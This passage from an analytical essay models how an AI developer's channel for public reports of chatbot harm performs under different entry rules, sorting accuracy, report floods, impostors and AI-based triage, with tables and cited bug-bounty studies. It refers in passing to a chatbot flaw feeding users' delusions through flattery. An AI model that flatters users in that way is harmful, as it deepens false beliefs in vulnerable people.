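| Researchers and staff only | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Open, no sorting | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Open, sorted | 68 | 31 | 21 |
| Graded standing | 73 | 49 | 42 |

Graded standing keeps the team's finds from falling below 35 because the team reviews reports from the public only in the hours left over from researchers' and staff reports. Even a million bad reports from the public could use up only those leftover hours, so the team would still find what it would have found if the public couldn't submit reports.

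A company that admitted only researchers and staff wouldn't pay a dozen people, though, because it could run that channel on 440 hours a month. It is fairer to look at what the other 1,560 hours add, which is about 38 more true alarms at roughly 41 hours each. That seems like little time to spend finding a flaw that might be feeding thousands of people's delusions.

When reports flood in, harmed users do badly under this version because they share a queue with the people causing the flood. The team could review harmed users' reports second and leave everyone else until last. It would then find 24 of the harmed users' 30 true alarms, bringing the total to 59 before it opened anyone else's reports. But anyone can tick a box marked "I was harmed". The developer could ask for the date and time of the conversation and check that it exists, which would at least make lying more work.

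### The sorting formula

Let p be the share of incoming reports that are true, k the share of true reports that the sort keeps, and f the share of false reports that it lets through. Then:

confirmed rate after sorting = kp / (kp + f(1 − p))

In the ordinary month, p is 85/2,710, k is 0.8 and f is 0.1, which gives 68/330.5, or about 21%. The sort multiplies the odds that a report is true by k/f, which is 8 for the good sort and about 2.7 for the bad one.

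The formula explains why a team's results can get worse in a flood even if its sorters work just as well. In the flood, p drops from 3.1% to 1.3%, which lowers the confirmed rate after sorting from 21% to 9%. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) describes the same effect in a tool that sorts warnings about flaws in JavaScript packages. Adding harmless packages to the test didn't change the share of real flaws that the tool caught, but it made more of its warnings false. An operator whose confirmed rate drops should therefore check the volume of reports before blaming the sorters.

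A sorter can usually raise k only by letting more false reports through. This is worthwhile in a quiet month, since the team has time to review the extra reports and a true report that the sort rejects is probably lost. When there are more reports than the team can review, a stricter sort may help the team find more true reports, because a true report that passes is no use if nobody reviews it.

Ten minutes is enough to judge how well a report is written, which used to be a reasonable clue to its reliability. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that clear, well-organized reports once tended to come from careful people, but a language model can now give any claim the same polish. Writing quality could even mislead when the alarm is about a chatbot, since a frightened relative may write a rambling account of something that really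 happened. Checking whether the conversation is in the logs would be a better use of the ten minutes.

### What another group of filers adds

Only 1% of everyone else's reports are true. The decision to exclude this group should depend on how many extra true alarms it brings and what the team would otherwise do with the hours spent reviewing its reports, rather than on that rate alone.

| Group | True alarms found | Hours needed | Hours per true alarm |
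|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, unsorted | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| Researchers, unsorted | 30 | 400 | 13 |
| Harmed users, sorted | 24 | 424 | 18 |
| Everyone else, sorted | 16 | 1,189 | 74 |

The reviews would take 2,053 hours, slightly more than the team has, so the team finds 73 true alarms under graded standing instead of 75. Without the "everyone else" group, the total would be 59. That group has by far the worst accuracy, but it adds 14 true alarms, nearly three times as many as the staff, who have the best accuracy. In the flood, each of its true alarms would take 216 hours to find, which is a reason to read its reports last but not to refuse them.

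Accuracy also doesn't measure whether anyone else would have reported the same thing. If researchers doubled their output by testing the same flaws twice, their confirmed rate would stay at 30% and the developer would learn nothing new. The mother in Utah saw something at home that no researcher was there to see. Patients' and professionals' drug reports in Britain also overlapped very little, which suggests that different kinds of filers often raise different alarms.

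Some bug bounty platforms have tried to reduce bad reports by making every report harder to file. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists several such barriers. Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina takes a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam but refunds if the report was an honest mistake.

Oyama and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when such barriers help the company that receives the reports. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws, and the barrier burdens only the researchers. In the main example, it cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports cost the company nothing, the barrier would raise its total costs by 9%, because attackers would find more of the flaws first. Receiving fewer reports saves the company more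 when each one is more expensive to read, and above a certain reading cost the savings outweigh the losses. That threshold rises with the damage from a missed flaw, so companies facing the most damage should be the slowest to put up barriers.

The model leaves out junk reports, the main reason for having barriers, so it probably makes barriers look worse than they are. It also fits a chatbot's flattery only loosely, since no attacker is racing to find it. But the harm continues while nobody reports it, so losing an honest filer does similar damage. Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter that removes only worthless reports beats a barrier, because it saves the same reading time without driving researchers away. They add that a filter that precise is hard to build. In the caseload, precision is the difference between the sort that rejects 90% of false reports and the one that rejects 70%.

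### Alarms of unequal gravity, and duplicates

The example counts every true alarm equally, but a staff warning about a flaw in next week's release may be worth more than the tenth complaint about an old one. Sorting everyone's reports loses 7 of the 35 true alarms from researchers and staff and gains 40 from other people. The researchers-and-staff rule is better only if its alarms are worth, on average, more than about 5.7 times (40/7) as much as other people's, which is possible for some products. The question matters less under graded standing, which keeps all 35 of the researchers' and staff's alarms.

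Sorters should consider how serious a reported problem would be as well as how likely the report is to be true. A report with a 5% chance of being true deserves four hours if it is about a chatbot telling patients to stop taking their medication, but probably doesn't if it is about a chatbot being rude.

Several of the 85 true alarms may describe the same flaw. The Linux kernel's security team has had this problem on a large scale. Willison (2026) quotes a member who wrote that the team used to get two or three reports a week and now gets 5 to 10 a day, most of them correct, and that different people report the same bug every day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code, and Tom's Hardware explains that they couldn't see one another's reports because the security mailing list is private. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes him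 as saying people spend all their time forwarding reports or explaining that the team fixed the bug a month ago.

Duplicates waste hours unless the sorter links them before the full review, but they also make the team less likely to miss a flaw reported through an open channel. In the flood, the team finds about 24% of true reports under the open rule. If five people report the same flaw and each report has an independent 24% chance of being found, the team has a 1 − 0.76^5, or about 75%, chance of finding at least one. With ten reports, the chance is about 94%. Even a badly overloaded team would then probably notice a problem that many people report, and it would mostly miss warnings that only one person sends.

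Those lone warnings often matter most, because the first person to notice a flaw is alone. The calculation also assumes that sorting errors are independent. If sorters dismiss every account of a relative's delusions as a family quarrel, the tenth such report is no more likely to get through than the first.

### Impostors and insiders

Graded standing gives people a reason to pose as researchers. An ordinary false report takes about 34 minutes on average, because the team spends ten minutes sorting each one and reviews only one in ten. A false report from someone posing as a researcher takes four hours. At that rate, 390 impostors would use up all 1,560 hours meant for other people. With 1,000 impostors, the team would have 1,110 reports to review first and time for only 500, so the supposed floor of 35 would fall to about 16 (35 × 500/1,110).

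The developer therefore has to protect the priority queue. It could verify that people are researchers before giving them priority, while still letting anyone file without proving who they are. It could also limit the hours spent on the queue, sort whatever exceeds the limit, and withdraw priority from people who keep sending bad reports. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* likewise sets a standard for conduct, asking researchers not to send "a high volume of low-quality reports", but doesn't ask for credentials.

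Verification can easily favor insiders. Suppose the developer accredits only researchers at well-known institutions, so that half of the true reports and half of the false reports from researchers go into the general queue. In an ordinary month, the team finds 72 true alarms instead of 73. In the flood, it finds 32 instead of 42, which is fewer than it would find if it admitted all researchers and staff and nobody else. An operator could run a biased accreditation scheme for a year without noticing any harm, then miss about a quarter of the true alarms it would otherwise have found during a flood.

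The Node.js project shows how a record-based rule can become stricter. After receiving more than 30 reports in a month over the holidays, it began to require a minimum reputation score on HackerOne but still allowed newcomers a few reports. It ended that exception in February 2026. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) tells newcomers to message the team on Slack, a workplace chat service, so they can still raise an alarm only if they find the right person to ask.

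A rule like this may shut out a few people who would have been exceptionally useful. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that after Google raised its top bounties by up to 200% in July 2024, the number of newcomers didn't increase, but a few very productive ones joined. Most reports to Google's bounties don't lead to any bug in a product, so a program can attract valuable newcomers even when few of its reports are confirmed.

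Reviewers may also favor familiar names. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2025) compared 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports that had received different verdicts. In 60% of pairs the filer with the higher reputation got the better verdict, and in 25% the filer with the lower reputation did. Part of this gap may exist because an accepted report raises its filer's reputation. Still, showing reviewers the evidence before the filer's name and record, as with declared interests, would take little effort.

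### Sorting by AI

If a language model does the sorting, the team keeps all 2,000 hours for full reviews. The benefit depends on which reports the model passes on. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge HackerOne reports with no other guidance. It kept 91% of valid reports but rejected only 28% of invalid ones. At those rates, the team in the example would find about 20 true alarms through the open channel in an ordinary month, barely more than with no sorting.

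GPT-5 did much better when the researchers gave it similar past reports and the reasons reviewers had rejected some of them. It then kept 89% of valid reports and rejected 86% of invalid ones, although the researchers tested this on only one type of flaw. In the example, these rates would yield 76 true alarms, more than graded standing yields with human sorters. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may need less help.

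A channel for alarms about chatbots would start without such a file of past decisions. Once the channel had one, the model would learn the reviewers' mistakes along with their knowledge. If the first reviewers had rejected relatives' accounts for lacking technical detail, the model would keep rejecting such accounts, and do so faster. The operator should therefore correct the file whenever someone wins an appeal.

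Models have also been poor at judging how serious reports are. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight older models, including GPT-4o, on rating the severity of 240 security reports. With prompting alone, none gave the right level to more than half of them, and the models overrated at least 45% in every version of the test. When the models had an example to follow, none recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. They tended to treat what a filer said could happen as something that had happened. Overrating a single report is safer than underrating it, but if a model marks most reports as urgent, the label does little to help reviewers decide which to read first.

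### What an operator should publish

Outsiders can't tell from an entry rule whether a channel works. Four published measures would help them, as long as they know which results on each one indicate failure.

| Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Confirmed rate and number of true alarms, by type of filer | The rate rises while the number falls |
| Time to first answer, by type of filer | Priority filers get quick answers while everyone else waits longer each month |
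| Share of serious incidents first learned of elsewhere | The share rises, or earlier reports of those incidents turn up among the rejects |
| Reversals on appeal, by type of filer | Many reversals for one group, or almost no appeals at all |

Judging a channel by its confirmed rate alone can reward a developer for restricting who may raise alarms, even when it then finds fewer true ones. If the developer in the example replaced its sorted open channel with one for researchers and staff, its confirmed rate would rise from 21% to 32%, but it would find 35 true alarms instead of 68. The model by Oyama and colleagues shows a similar problem. As the barrier drives researchers away, those who remain each win more often, so a platform that tracks success per researcher records an improvement even though the group finds fewer flaws.

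Time to first answer should be measured to the first reply from someone who has read the report, because an automatic receipt arrives within seconds however long the queue is. In software security, CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* describes 24 to 48 hours as a common time to acknowledge a report. Node.js promises an acknowledgment within five days and a fuller answer within ten in its *Security Reporting*. A directive quoted in HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires US federal agencies to set and track target times for acknowledging a report, assessing it and resolving the problem. An AI developer could publish the median and the slowest tenth of response times for each group, because a single average could hide long waits for the public if researchers get fast replies.

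The most direct test of coverage is the share of serious incidents that the operator first learned of outside its reporting channel. The operator lists the serious incidents revealed by the press, courts, regulators or its own monitoring, then searches the channel for earlier reports of each. If there are none, people may not know about the channel or may not qualify to use it. If an earlier report was rejected during sorting, the problem is in the sorting. An outside body should keep the list, because a company that decides which incidents are serious can improve its own score.

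This measure is slow because serious incidents are rare, and a change from two in five to three in five means little. Oyama and colleagues calculate that, in their main example, a company could detect the fall in valid reports after about 13 events but would need about 112 to detect the rise in successful attacks. A drop in true alarms from one type of filer is therefore an earlier warning than a rise in missed incidents.

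Checking a random sample of rejected reports is a slow way to find the sort's mistakes. In the ordinary month the sort rejects about 2,380 reports, of which 17 are true. The team would have to review about 700 of them to find five true ones, which would take 2,800 hours. Slipping 50 old reports with known outcomes into the queue and counting how many of the true ones the sorters keep would take much less time.

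Appeals are also an easy way to find mistakes, because the people who appeal usually know something the reviewer missed. The security company GitGuardian, for example, had reports of leaked private keys closed without a reward because reviewers wanted proof that the keys worked. According to Oyama and colleagues, obtaining that proof would have meant carrying out an attack. After several reversals of that kind, an operator would know to change the rule on evidence, not just the individual decisions. A low number of reversals is reassuring only if people are appealing. If researchers appeal one rejection in ten and families appeal none, the families may not know that they can.
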